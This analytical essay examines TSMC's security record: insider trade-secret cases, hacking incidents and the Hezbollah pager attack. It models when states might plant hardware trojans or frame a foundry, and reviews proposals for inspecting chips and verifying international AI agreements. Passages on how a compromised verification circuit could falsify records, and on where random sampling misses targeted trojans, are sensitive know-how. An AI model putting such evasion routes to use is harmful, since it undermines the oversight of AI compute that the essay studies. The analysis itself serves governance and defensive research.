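The best evidence about TSMC's internal security comes from criminal cases against its own engineers. On 30 July 2026, Taiwan's Supreme Court rejected appeals by two of them, Chen Li-ming and Chen Wei-chieh, making their prison sentences of ten and six years final. Both were convicted in the Tokyo Electron case, according to Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC employees receive final sentences in trade secret leak case*. Tokyo Electron is Japan's largest maker of chip-manufacturing equipment and one of TSMC's main suppliers.

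Chen Li-ming was an engineer at TSMC before he joined Tokyo Electron's Taiwanese subsidiary. To help his new employer sell etching machines for TSMC's most advanced processes, he asked former colleagues for confidential data on how such machines performed. From August 2023, two of them, Wu Ping-chun and Ko Yi-ping, opened internal documents on their work laptops while he photographed the screens with his phone, according to 香港中通社's *台積電洩密案 兩前工程師各判10年、6年徒刑* (2026).

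Bruyas (2026) reports in *TSMC trade secrets case yields first convictions in Taiwan* that TSMC's own monitoring picked up "abnormal access" to confidential files. The company investigated and went to the authorities on 8 July 2025, according to Hsieh, Chang and Wu (2025) in *3 TSMC employees indicted on trade secret theft charges*. By then, nearly two years had passed since the first requests.

The monitoring was less effective against Chen Wei-chieh. He had no permission to use the database he wanted, so he borrowed an unwitting colleague's login and used it from May 2024 to June 2025. Prosecutors left him out of their first indictment, in August 2025. Bruyas reports that Chen Li-ming later identified him, and prosecutors charged him in January 2026, along with Tokyo Electron's subsidiary (Focus Taiwan's *3 men, Tokyo Electron Taiwan indicted over new TSMC trade secret theft* (2026)).

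In March 2026 Taiwan's Intellectual Property and Commercial Court explained why it was keeping both men in custody (智慧財產及商業法院, 2026). It noted that Chen Wei-chieh replaced his phone and work computer soon after he heard about the investigation, and it listed TSMC's account and monitoring records as evidence against him. So TSMC's records helped to prove what he had done, but they apparently hadn't led anyone to him.

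His method also exposes a weakness in the logging scheme from *Fab Forensics*, which records the login used for each change to a layout file. If an intruder had made a change using a colleague's login, the log would have pointed to that innocent colleague.

Reports differ on what Chen Wei-chieh took. Focus Taiwan describes it as 14-nanometre technology, while Bruyas, who cites the ruling, writes 14 angstroms, or 1.4 nm. 1.4 nm is much more likely, because the court considered the technology critical to keeping TSMC's lead, and 14 nm chips are a decade old. The other documents concerned TSMC's 2 nm process. None of the reports mentions customers' layout files or an altered chip.

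There is also no sign that a foreign government was involved. The documents went to a supplier that wanted to sell more machines, and TSMC told the court they went no further than the subsidiary and its Japanese parent. The parent says neither company took part in the theft. The subsidiary must pay NT$100 million (about $3 million) to TSMC and NT$50 million to the treasury.

The prison sentences probably deter engineers more than possible damage to TSMC's reputation does. Wu and Ko received three years and two years, although both confessed and obtained written forgiveness from the company. Taiwan created the offence in 2022, when it extended its National Security Act to cover the theft of important technologies. But an intelligence service can tell a recruit that nobody will find out, or offer to get him out of the country. Prosecutors also can't do anything about a hacker in another country.

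### The indictment of July 2026

On 20 July 2026, ten days before the Supreme Court's ruling, prosecutors charged a former TSMC deputy manager with copying 21 confidential documents to use in China. They asked for a seven-year sentence. According to Liu's *Ex-TSMC worker indicted for alleged trade secret theft*, this is Taiwan's first prosecution over an alleged attempt to take such technology to China.

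Prosecutors charged one person. Chen's *Taiwan indicts ex-TSMC employees in first China-linked national core tech espionage case* (2026), in the trade newspaper DIGITIMES, reported four defendants, but every other account describes one, including Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC manager indicted over alleged bid to leak secrets to China* (2026). Two days later a court extended one man's detention by three months, and CNA's *涉取得關鍵技術意圖外流中國 台積電前副理續羈押* (2026) names him. DIGITIMES may have confused the case with the Tokyo Electron case, in which the court convicted four engineers in April.

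According to the indictment, the deputy manager and Ding Xiaohu planned a company in China between May 2023 and February 2024 that would analyse semiconductor materials and hire experienced engineers from Taiwan. The deputy manager allegedly copied the documents on manufacturing processes and materials to impress Chinese investors and technical experts, and took the documents home to study.

Ding is the reported link to Chinese military espionage. techsoda's *Ex-TSMC Manager Indicted for Stealing 21 Trade Secrets for China* describes him as a Chinese citizen with a Hong Kong passport who had been visiting Taiwan since 2018, supposedly for religious exchanges, business and tourism. Investigators say he spent more than NT$10 million (about $300,000) on a spy network, recruited serving and retired Taiwanese officers, and encouraged military contacts not to resist if war came. The indictment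 mentions a possible connection to the Political Work Department of the Central Military Commission, the body that commands China's armed forces. Ding died of an illness in custody before his espionage trial ended, so no court has ruled on whether he worked for Chinese intelligence. The deputy manager is still awaiting trial.

It isn't completely clear who discovered the copying. Liu in the Taipei Times, TaiwanPlus' *TSMC Manager Indicted Over Trade Secrets Sold to China* and James (2026) in *Taiwan indicts ex-TSMC manager for allegedly stealing chip secrets for China* all trace the case to the inquiry into Ding. But Domino Theory's *Taiwan Issues First National Security Indictment for TSMC Leak to China* reports that TSMC alerted the authorities after noticing irregularities in the manager's use of its internal storage system. Both accounts could be true. TSMC may have noticed the copying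 without knowing whom it was for, and counter-intelligence officers may have found the connection with Ding in evidence they had seized from him.

Prosecutors say TSMC recovered all 21 documents before anyone could use them in China. That is a success for its monitoring, but the company couldn't recover whatever the deputy manager remembered. If the allegations are true, a suspected Chinese agent had a willing contact in TSMC's management and wanted him for a business that would strengthen China's chip industry. The published allegations give no sign that either man considered tampering with a chip.

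TSMC also sued Wei-Jen Lo, a former senior vice-president, in November 2025 because it believed he would take secrets to his new employer, Intel. Intel saw no merit in the accusation. TSMC is also the complainant in a criminal case over a 130 nm process for power-control chips. A secrecy order in that case summarises TSMC's account of its precautions, which include strict controls on remote connections to its servers and confidentiality agreements with employees (智慧財產及商業法院, 2026), but an employee with legitimate access can get around both.

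### Viruses and hackers

The most serious known computer incident at TSMC seems to have been an accident. On 3 August 2018, staff connected a new machine to a factory network without first scanning it for viruses. The machine carried a version of WannaCry, malware that had spread around the world the year before, and the infection quickly moved to other machines in several of TSMC's Taiwanese factories. TSMC noticed immediately because the machines stopped working, and restoring them all took about three days. It first estimated the cost at 3% of that quarter's revenue (around $250 million), and later recorded a direct loss of NT$2.6 billion (about $85 million). It said the virus hadn't damaged its data or exposed confidential information.

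This is the only case here in which foreign software is known to have reached the machines that make TSMC's chips. The virus wasn't aimed at TSMC, and it could only disrupt the machines, which is far easier than making them print a slightly different pattern that passes every test. But it came in with equipment that TSMC had bought, and a state could try the same route on purpose.

In June 2023 the criminal group LockBit claimed to have stolen TSMC's data and demanded $70 million. The hackers had broken into Kinmax, a company in Hsinchu that supplied TSMC with computer hardware. Kinmax said it discovered the break-in on 29 June, and that the intruders had reached a testing environment and taken mostly standard information about installing and configuring servers. That information might help somebody plan an attack on TSMC, but it doesn't provide access to its systems. TSMC said it had lost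 no customer information, and it stopped exchanging data with Kinmax.

Hackers have got much further at other Taiwanese chip companies. In 2020 the Taiwanese security company CyCraft reported that one group had broken into at least seven of them over the previous two years and stolen chip designs, source code and software tools. In some cases the group had stayed for more than a year. It altered the victims' login servers so that a single extra password opened every account while the normal passwords still worked, which made the hackers hard to distinguish from employees. CyCraft suspected China because of the hackers' language, working hours and holidays, which are only circumstantial evidence. CyCraft didn't name the victims, so outsiders can't tell whether TSMC was one of them.

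The Dutch newspaper NRC later reported that the same group had spent more than two years inside the network of NXP, a large chipmaker in the Netherlands. NXP found out only because investigators traced a break-in at an airline back to NXP's network.

In July 2025, the security company Proofpoint reported a new wave of attempts. Between March and June, three groups that it linked to the Chinese state had sent deceptive emails to Taiwanese chip designers, manufacturers and suppliers, and to financial analysts who covered the industry. One group posed as graduate students looking for jobs and wrote to recruitment staff, who have to open attachments from strangers. Proofpoint told Reuters there were about 15 to 20 targets, but neither Proofpoint nor Reuters named them or established that any attempt had worked. The findings are good evidence that China is interested in these companies, but they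 reveal very little about how well the companies defend themselves.

| Case | What outsiders reached | Who noticed | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo Electron (Wu and Ko) | Process documents | TSMC | Nearly two years |
| Tokyo Electron (Chen Wei-chieh) | Process documents, with a colleague's login | A co-defendant named him | More than a year |
| July 2026 indictment | 21 process documents, allegedly | TSMC, while investigators found the link to Ding | Not public |
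| 2018 virus | Factory machines | TSMC | Almost no time |
| Kinmax | A supplier's server settings | Kinmax | Not public |
| CyCraft's report | Designs and source code at seven or more companies | CyCraft | Over a year in some cases |
| Proofpoint's report | Nothing, as far as is known | Proofpoint | Does not apply |

TSMC noticed some of these cases itself, whereas neither SolarWinds nor Gemalto's customers noticed the attacks that affected them on their own. The delays in detection are less reassuring, because a foundry usually needs only about three months to turn a layout file into chips. An intruder who stayed unnoticed for a year would have been present while many products went through the factory.

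### Why altering a chip is harder than copying a file

All of these cases involve access or theft, and none involves an altered chip. It would be a mistake to treat stealing a document as halfway to inserting a trojan.

Altering a chip layout is harder than stealing a document, because the altered chip still has to work. A thief only has to read a document once, and even a bad copy may be useful. If a change to the layout damages the circuit, the chip fails its tests and engineers start looking for the reason. Whoever makes the change therefore has to understand the customer's design, which the customer's own engineers may have spent years on, and know what the foundry will check afterwards. They also need permission to edit the file, and they have to act in the short period before the foundry makes the masks. Few employees are likely to have all of this knowledge and access, so a state would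 probably need several of them.

Each additional recruit raises the risk of exposure. If there is a 30% chance that any one employee will report the approach, a spy who needs four employees faces a 76% chance of being reported. The four would also have to keep the secret for as long as the chips were in use. In the Tokyo Electron case, one participant informed on another within months of his arrest.

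These difficulties don't make tampering impossible. A state's own chip designers could work on a stolen layout in their own country for as long as they liked. A hacker who controlled the right software might also not need insiders, as in the SolarWinds attack. The record of theft is some evidence that a state could complete the early stages of such an operation, but there is no public evidence that anyone has completed the later stages at TSMC.

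A spy who steals a chip's design may be able to break into the chip without making any alteration that others could find. CyCraft's Chad Duffy told WIRED that somebody with a deep understanding of a chip's design could simulate attacks on it and find weaknesses before the chip went on sale. The spy could then get in through the designer's own mistakes.

### Gold Apollo's pagers

The best-known recent case of a state hiding something in a product also involved a Taiwanese company. On 17 September 2024, thousands of pagers exploded in Lebanon and Syria, most of them belonging to members of Hezbollah, a Lebanese armed group and political party. Walkie-talkies exploded the next day. The two attacks killed dozens of people, including children, and injured around 3,000. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, acknowledged in November that he had approved the pager operation.

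The pagers carried the name of Gold Apollo, a small manufacturer near Taipei. Its founder, Hsu Ching-kuang, told reporters the next day that his company hadn't made them. He said it had licensed its brand about three years earlier to BAC Consulting, a company in Budapest, which had designed and produced this model. He also said that some of BAC's payments had been strange. BAC's chief executive told NBC that she was only an intermediary. The Hungarian government said that BAC had no factory in Hungary and that the pagers had never been in the country. The New York Times, citing intelligence officers, reported that BAC was an Israeli front and that Israelis had made the pagers.

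Taiwanese investigators searched several premises and questioned Hsu and a woman whose company was connected to the deal. Prosecutors closed the case in November 2024. They concluded that a firm called Frontier Group Entity had made the pagers outside Taiwan, with Gold Apollo's permission to use the trademark. They found no evidence that anyone in Taiwan had knowingly taken part.

The explosives in Hezbollah's pagers were in the batteries, so the attack didn't involve altered chips. Gold Apollo had licensed its brand by contract, so nobody had to break into the company. Hezbollah trusted a familiar brand and didn't know who had made the product. Nvidia deals directly with TSMC and sends its designs to TSMC's own factories, so nobody could sell it a counterfeit TSMC chip in this way. The buyer of a finished server is more like Hezbollah, since it may know only the names on the parts.

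Gold Apollo is privately owned, and there seem to be no published figures for its sales since the attack. It faced no charges. The known harm to the company is a criminal investigation and a name that people around the world now associate with exploding pagers, which Hsu called very embarrassing. If he told the truth, his company didn't know what it was lending its name to, so the risk of such harm couldn't have restrained it. At most, that risk could have given him a reason to look harder at the strange payments. The walkie-talkies carried the brand of Icom, a Japanese company that had stopped making the model ten years earlier. Icom thought they were probably counterfeits, which would mean nobody had asked it for a licence.

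## What restrains the outside state itself

Israel's prime minister approved the pager operation, but Gold Apollo faced the criminal investigation and the embarrassment. A state that secretly alters a foundry's chips may likewise care little about what happens to the foundry. Any restraint on such a state would have to come from what the state itself could lose.

### The state's condition

Suppose that a state expects to gain G from a trojan. As before, p is the chance that someone discovers it. Let q be the chance that people then correctly blame the state, R the cost to the state of any retaliation, and D the damage it would suffer itself if people stopped trusting the foundry. The risk of exposure deters the state if

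G < p × (q × R + D)

This condition doesn't include V, the value of TSMC's future profit. Doubling TSMC's profit would therefore give a foreign government no more reason to avoid tampering with the company's chips.

The state also benefits if the foundry gets the blame, so it has a reason to leave evidence that points there. If investigators conclude that TSMC's managers planted the trojan, or that a corrupt engineer acted alone, they may stop looking. The state then escapes retaliation, and TSMC loses customers over something a foreign government did. Even without planted evidence, naming the right culprit can take months. The US government formally blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service for the SolarWinds attack in April 2021, four months after FireEye discovered the attack.

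The table uses invented numbers: a 10% chance of discovery, and retaliation that would cost the state $40 billion.

| Damage to the state from lost trust (D) | Expected cost if q is 50% | Expected cost if q is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | $22 billion | $20.2 billion |
| $20 billion | $4 billion | $2.2 billion |
| None | $2 billion | $0.2 billion |
| −$50 billion (the state benefits) | −$3 billion | −$4.8 billion |

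Shifting the blame lets a state avoid almost all of the harm if it doesn't depend on the foundry, but not much of it if it depends heavily, because it then needs the chips whoever the culprit was. The state in the last row wants people to lose trust in the foundry, so it gains something if the tampering is exposed.

### The United States

The United States belongs near the top of the table. North American companies provided 78% of TSMC's revenue in the second quarter of 2026, or about $31 billion, according to 华尔街见闻's *没等来 “吊炸天”！“还凑合” 台积电扛不起 AI 大叙事了？* (2026). Their dependence on factories in Taiwan won't end soon. In October 2026, TSMC's chairman, C. C. Wei, told investors that the company would build 13 factories for advanced chips and packaging in Taiwan over the next few years, and five or six abroad. TSMC's second Arizona factory should start volume production in the third quarter of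 2027.

If American companies could no longer trust TSMC's processors, they would have to slow their work on AI or continue it with chips they suspected. Someone else might also learn how to trigger the trojan. In 2015, the network equipment maker Juniper disclosed that someone had tampered with its firewall software, which used Dual EC, the random-number generator the NSA had promoted. Researchers found that the intruder had replaced one of the generator's two points, which could let the intruder read the traffic instead.

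Washington would be foolish to put a trojan in chips that its own companies rely on, but it might consider altering only chips bound for a rival. When TSMC makes a chip that a Chinese company designed, it uses masks specific to that chip, so a trojan in those masks wouldn't reach any American data centre. A processor like Nvidia's H200 is harder to target because Chinese and American buyers get the same chip. To alter only the Chinese copies, someone would need a second set of masks, or would have to tamper with finished processors on their way to the buyer, as the NSA did with Cisco's equipment.

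This option would make D much smaller, but not zero. TSMC's customers in Europe, Japan and South Korea would wonder whether Washington had made an exception for them. American technology companies might also lose sales. In February 2015, Reuters reported that a Chinese government purchasing list had included 60 Cisco products in 2012 and none by late 2014. Snowden's disclosures probably contributed to the drop, although China also wanted to help its own manufacturers.

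However, Washington's own export controls have removed most of the suitable targets. New rules took effect on 19 November 2026, and TSMC has since halted affected Chinese orders for chips at 16 nm and below unless the customer has an American licence, according to The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026). TSMC could previously check a Chinese design's computing power and other characteristics itself and decide that the controls didn't apply, but now it has to presume that they do. Without a licence, affected customers can generally order only 28 nm and 40 nm chips, and only if these don't use the fast memory or advanced packaging that AI processors need.

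Outsiders can also check these chips fairly well, as *Red Team vs. Blue Team* showed. A clever attacker would hide a trojan better than that experiment did, but an American trojan in a 28 nm chip would still be much more likely to be found than one in a 3 nm chip.

China could also retaliate. Ruberry (2026) writes in *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* that more than 5% of the equipment and materials American chipmakers buy comes from China, and that China has about 90% of the rare earths needed to make semiconductors. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick saw China's 2025 restrictions on rare-earth exports as a sign that it was increasingly willing to escalate, though they thought its economic leverage might shrink over time. Beijing responds even to measures much milder than sabotage. After the announcement of the November rules, a foreign ministry spokesperson accused the United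 States of economic coercion and promised "necessary measures", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026).

### How much China still needs TSMC

China has less to lose than the United States if people stop trusting TSMC, and the amount is shrinking. Customers in China provided 9% of TSMC's revenue in the last quarter of 2025, or about $3 billion, according to TSMC's *Quarterly Management Report* (2026). In the second quarter of 2026, they spent about $2.4 billion, or 6% of revenue, and North American customers spent about 13 times as much.

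Both figures predate the November rules. A source told Reuters that until then, some Chinese AI chip designers still had access to TSMC's 7 nm process, even though TSMC had told such companies in 2024 that it would stop making their most advanced products. Reuters couldn't verify how those chips had been made. The US government now keeps a list of approved chip designers, which includes no company from mainland China, according to The Straits Times.

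*TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* (Morales, 2026) says the rules threaten supplies of Chinese-designed chips for smartphones, televisions and cars as well as AI, because foundries can no longer rely on what customers tell them about a chip's performance. An industry source quoted in *美 수출통제 강화에 삼성·TSMC, 중국행 첨단 칩 일부 출하 중단* (박, 2026) expects Washington to license ordinary smartphone chips, but warns that delays could badly disrupt production. If Washington does grant those licenses, China's direct purchases of advanced chips will recover to some extent.

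Revenue figures also leave out China's indirect dependence. China assembles iPhones, and its own phone makers, such as Xiaomi, buy many of their processors from MediaTek in Taiwan and Qualcomm in the United States, which rely heavily on TSMC. A war that stopped TSMC's factories would hurt all of these businesses. A tampering scandal would hurt them less, since TSMC would keep delivering chips and phone makers have less to fear from a trojan than operators of military systems or data centres do.

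China's own chips are only a partial substitute. Huawei's Kirin 9030 Pro, which SMIC manufactures, was the most advanced chip made in China when it appeared in late 2025. *Can China's chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?* (Lee, 2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis judged that the chip performed like the processor in a three-year-old flagship Android phone.

But the Chinese government is pushing companies to accept such chips. *China chip substitution accelerates as chill effect looms* (Liu, 2026) reported in July 2026 that China's AI giants were buying more domestic processors under direct pressure from Beijing. The same month, Chinese regulators were asking companies about rules that would stop TSMC and other foreign firms from making advanced chips designed by Huawei, Alibaba or ByteDance, according to The Express Tribune's *China considers tighter export controls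 on AI models and chips* (2026). The regulators hadn't decided anything, and Reuters couldn't confirm the original Financial Times report. If the report is true, Beijing was considering giving up much of its companies' access to TSMC four months before Washington ended most of that access.

So China's D is probably positive but small, and American export controls make it smaller. They also leave Washington with less to threaten, because it has already cut off China's access to advanced chips. At the end of November, White House adviser Kevin Hassett said the United States would tighten its controls further if it confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China (Tao, 2026, *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*). If smuggling alone can trigger new controls, China has less reason to fear them as a punishment for tampering. Tariffs and financial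 sanctions would still hurt, though China could retaliate by restricting rare earth exports.

### When the scandal is the aim

The last row of the table may describe China. If the silicon shield theory is right that Taiwan's chips give the United States a reason to defend the island, a government that wants Taiwan isolated might see TSMC's disgrace as a gain.

Such a government would want people to find the trojan. With p close to 1, only retaliation restrains it, and the condition becomes

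q × R > the value of the scandal to the state

If the scandal is worth $50 billion to the outside state and retaliation would cost it $40 billion, the state isn't deterred even if it is certain to be blamed. If retaliation would cost $100 billion, the state holds back only if it thinks the chance of being correctly blamed is above 50%, and it would design the operation to keep that chance low.

The outside state might not even need to alter a chip. It could break into a customer's network and edit the stored copy of a layout file, as Moos did in the *Red Team vs. Blue Team* experiment. When someone later compared the file with the chip, the foundry would appear to have changed the design. Backups might reveal the edit, and so would a digital fingerprint of the file that both companies had signed when the customer sent it.

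Intelligence services do plant false clues. In February 2018, malware disrupted computers at the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea. Part of its code seemed to match earlier North Korean malware, but the security company Kaspersky soon showed that somebody had forged the match. The United States charged six Russian military intelligence officers over this and other attacks in October 2020, more than two and a half years after the ceremony. If charges took that long after tampering at TSMC, customers would already have made many of their decisions about new suppliers.

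A government can also simply make an accusation. In May 2023, China's internet regulator announced that products of the American memory-chip maker Micron posed serious security risks, and barred operators of important infrastructure from buying them. It published no technical details. Like the later summons to Nvidia over the H20, the ban worked because the regulator could tell Chinese buyers what to do. Nvidia and Apple wouldn't leave TSMC on the word of a Chinese regulator. A false story that reached them through a Western magazine might do more, but Supermicro's sales grew after such a report. Supermicro's customers could examine their motherboards, though, and nobody outside TSMC can yet do the same for a 3 nm processor.

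There is no public evidence that anyone has tried to frame TSMC in any of these ways.

### Why Beijing might hold back

China has several reasons not to tamper with chips. The United States would probably retaliate severely if it found proof that China had sabotaged the processors in most American AI data centres, and American officials might see the sabotage as preparation for war. Taiwanese voters would also be less likely to accept a peaceful settlement with Beijing.

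The harm to Chinese companies that use TSMC is a weaker reason for restraint than it was a few years ago. The companies that still depend on TSMC most are phone makers and assemblers, and they would suffer only if a tampering scandal interrupted deliveries.

Beijing may also want to inherit a working chip industry, which is a good reason not to bomb the factories but a weaker reason not to damage TSMC's reputation. A discredited TSMC would still have its machines and engineers, and China could use them for its own needs even if no American company placed another order. But Mark Liu argues that the factories can't run without foreign supplies, which suggests that China would inherit a working industry only if the takeover were peaceful. Foreign customers and their trust would then be worth a lot.

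A scandal might also backfire on China. It would encourage the United States to move production to Arizona and to pay for new factories at Intel and Samsung. China would then gradually lose the ability to slow American AI by cutting off Taiwan's chips. And if Chinese intelligence had people inside TSMC, an operation meant to be discovered would risk exposing them and losing the secrets they could steal in the coming years.

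These reasons make planting a trojan look like a poor plan for China, at least while it can wait. They apply much less to a false claim that one exists, because a forged document or an anonymous tip costs almost nothing, endangers no agents and is easy to deny.

### International norms

In 2015, a UN group of experts from 20 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed on a set of voluntary norms for state behavior in cyberspace. Under one of them, states should take reasonable steps to protect the integrity of supply chains and seek to prevent the use of "harmful hidden functions", which would include hardware trojans. But the norm doesn't plainly forbid states to plant such functions themselves.

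The Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace, a group of former officials and other experts with no power over governments, proposed a more direct rule in November 2018. It said that states and others should not tamper with products during development or production, or allow anyone else to, if this may "substantially impair the stability of cyberspace". The commission explained that a state could still tamper with a small number of devices for military espionage or a criminal investigation. The rule might therefore allow the NSA's interception of Cisco's shipments, but it would forbid a trojan in the masks of a popular AI processor. It is less clear whether the rule would forbid a trojan in a chip that only one Chinese company buys, which is the kind the United States would have most reason to plant.

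Another UN expert report in 2021 advised states to adopt measures that prohibit harmful hidden functions in products. UN members reaffirmed the 2015 norms by consensus that year, and in 2025 they agreed to set up a permanent forum for further talks. China also proposed, in its 2020 Global Initiative on Data Security, that companies should not install backdoors in their products.

No state appears to have faced a penalty specifically for breaking any of these norms. They are voluntary, and no court or inspectorate applies them. The American response to SolarWinds came closest to such a penalty. In April 2021, Washington expelled ten Russian diplomats and sanctioned six Russian technology companies, among other measures, but it was also punishing Russia for election interference and other acts. The sanctions evidently didn't end such operations, since Microsoft announced in January 2024 that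 the same Russian service had broken into its corporate email. The United States seems to have faced no comparable penalty over Crypto AG, nor Israel over the pagers.

The norms may still increase R a little, because a government that wants its allies to join in sanctions can point to a rule the offender has accepted. But it has to show who the offender was, and the norms don't make that easier.

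### What verification research assumes about foundries

Researchers studying how countries could verify an AI agreement have considered foundries from the viewpoint of two states that distrust each other. Suppose the United States and China agreed not to train AI models above a certain size. Each would want to know what the other's chips were doing. Inspectors could visit data centres, and a secure circuit in or beside each processor could record its activity. But a state that had secretly altered this circuit might be able to falsify the records or spy on the other side.

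In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) assume that well-resourced governments will try to cheat. They say that both sides can rely on the hardware only if its suppliers, including TSMC, have not introduced vulnerabilities. They propose inspections to check this rather than inferring it from TSMC's business model. That is sensible for a treaty, because TSMC's fear for its reputation doesn't restrain the states they worry about.

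*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) explains that if neither side trusts the designer or the foundry, they need two checks, one that the finished hardware matches the design and another that the design contains no backdoor. The first check could involve taking apart a random sample of chips and scanning them layer by layer, although the paper acknowledges the concern that this would be too slow for modern chips.

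It also suggests a shortcut, which is to check only the part of the hardware that handles security. If this part were a separate 28 nm chip with an area of two square millimetres, one microscope working at the speed of Puschner's team could image its lowest layer in about three days, compared with more than three years for a large AI processor. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a similar proposal, in which a "guarantee processor" in a sealed case monitors everything that enters or leaves the AI chip. Nobody has published how much this would slow the chip down. It would also do little for an owner who feared a trojan that destroyed the main processor.

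*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a draft treaty under which inspectors would continuously monitor declared clusters of AI chips, and the treaty's executive council might be able to disable chips remotely if it couldn't verify compliance. A state that had compromised this mechanism at the foundry could shut down its rival's AI industry. If no other method gives enough assurance, the draft requires operators to switch the chips off and inspectors to check that they stay off. This fallback requires much less trust in the foundry.

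Most of this hardware doesn't exist yet. Ansari classifies 20 such mechanisms and finds that the ones a treaty would need most are the least mature. He cites one estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years for enough data centres to have the new chips. He argues for aiming at hardware that reveals tampering, like the seals nuclear inspectors use, because tamper-proof hardware is unrealistic.

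### Monitoring and joint inspection

Inspection could restrain outside states as well as TSMC, because an inspector who finds a trojan stops it no matter who planted it. The independent monitor that Thacker proposed in the *Communications of the ACM* would have this advantage.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a strict version, with locked manufacturing equipment, detailed imaging and random sampling of finished chips under international oversight. It argues that this would make a covert backdoor very hard to insert. Scher and Thiergart consider factory inspections highly feasible within a year, with inspectors checking both the designs and randomly chosen chips. That timeline seems realistic for getting people and cameras into a factory but optimistic for examining the most advanced chips, since Karadağ and colleagues found no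 sign that academic researchers can reconstruct them.

The size of the sample matters if only some copies contain the trojan. Suppose inspectors always recognise an altered chip when they examine one. If 1% of the chips are altered, a random sample of 100 has a 63% chance of including at least one, and a sample of 300 has a 95% chance. If only 0.1% are altered, the sample of 300 has a 26% chance. Sampling therefore works well against a trojan in the normal masks, which alters every chip, but poorly when only a few chips are altered for a particular victim.

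In the earlier example, raising the chance of discovery from 10% to 50% would raise the expected cost of tampering from $4 billion to $20 billion for a state with a D of $20 billion. But for the state that would gain $50 billion from a scandal, exposure would become even more attractive, because inspectors would find the planted trojan sooner and announce it with more authority. To restrain that state, the monitor also has to establish who made the change. Signed fingerprints and editing records, like those in *Fab Forensics*, would help if someone outside TSMC held copies. The monitor could also inspect chips before they left the factory, because a trojan that never reached a customer would give a spy nothing and cause a much smaller scandal.

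Monitoring the people who make chips may be easier than inspecting the transistors. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to work well, including for checking claims about chip production. In the earlier example, a spy needed help from four employees, each with a 30% chance of reporting the approach, and so faced a 76% chance of being reported. If rewards and legal protection raised each employee's chance of reporting to 50%, the spy's chance of being reported would rise to 94%. These measures wouldn't affect a hacker who needs no insiders.

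Inspectors would also create risks, because they would need access to the layout files that TSMC promises to keep secret, and an intelligence service could recruit an inspector as easily as an engineer. A joint team of Americans and Chinese would have a strong incentive to catch each other's trojans, but Nvidia would be unlikely to want Chinese officials to study its next processor. Limiting inspections to file fingerprints, editing records and the security circuit would protect the designs but leave most of each chip unchecked.

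Nvidia, Apple and TSMC's other large customers could hire a monitor without waiting for a treaty. TSMC depends on them for most of its revenue, so it would find a joint request hard to refuse. The monitor could catch Chinese or American tampering without either government's consent. But China would find it less convincing, because it would suspect a monitor working for American companies of ignoring an American trojan.

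A monitor that both governments trusted would have to work in Taiwan, which China doesn't recognise as a state. As a precedent, the International Atomic Energy Agency has inspected Taiwan's nuclear facilities for decades under an arrangement that includes the United States, although Taiwan isn't a member of the agency. The inspectors would also need access to SMIC, since the United States would want to check the chips that China makes for itself. Ansari says that hardware-based verification is practical partly because so few companies make advanced chips, and warns that this is changing. Inspectors would also have to cover every new factory that Washington or Beijing pays for to depend less on TSMC.
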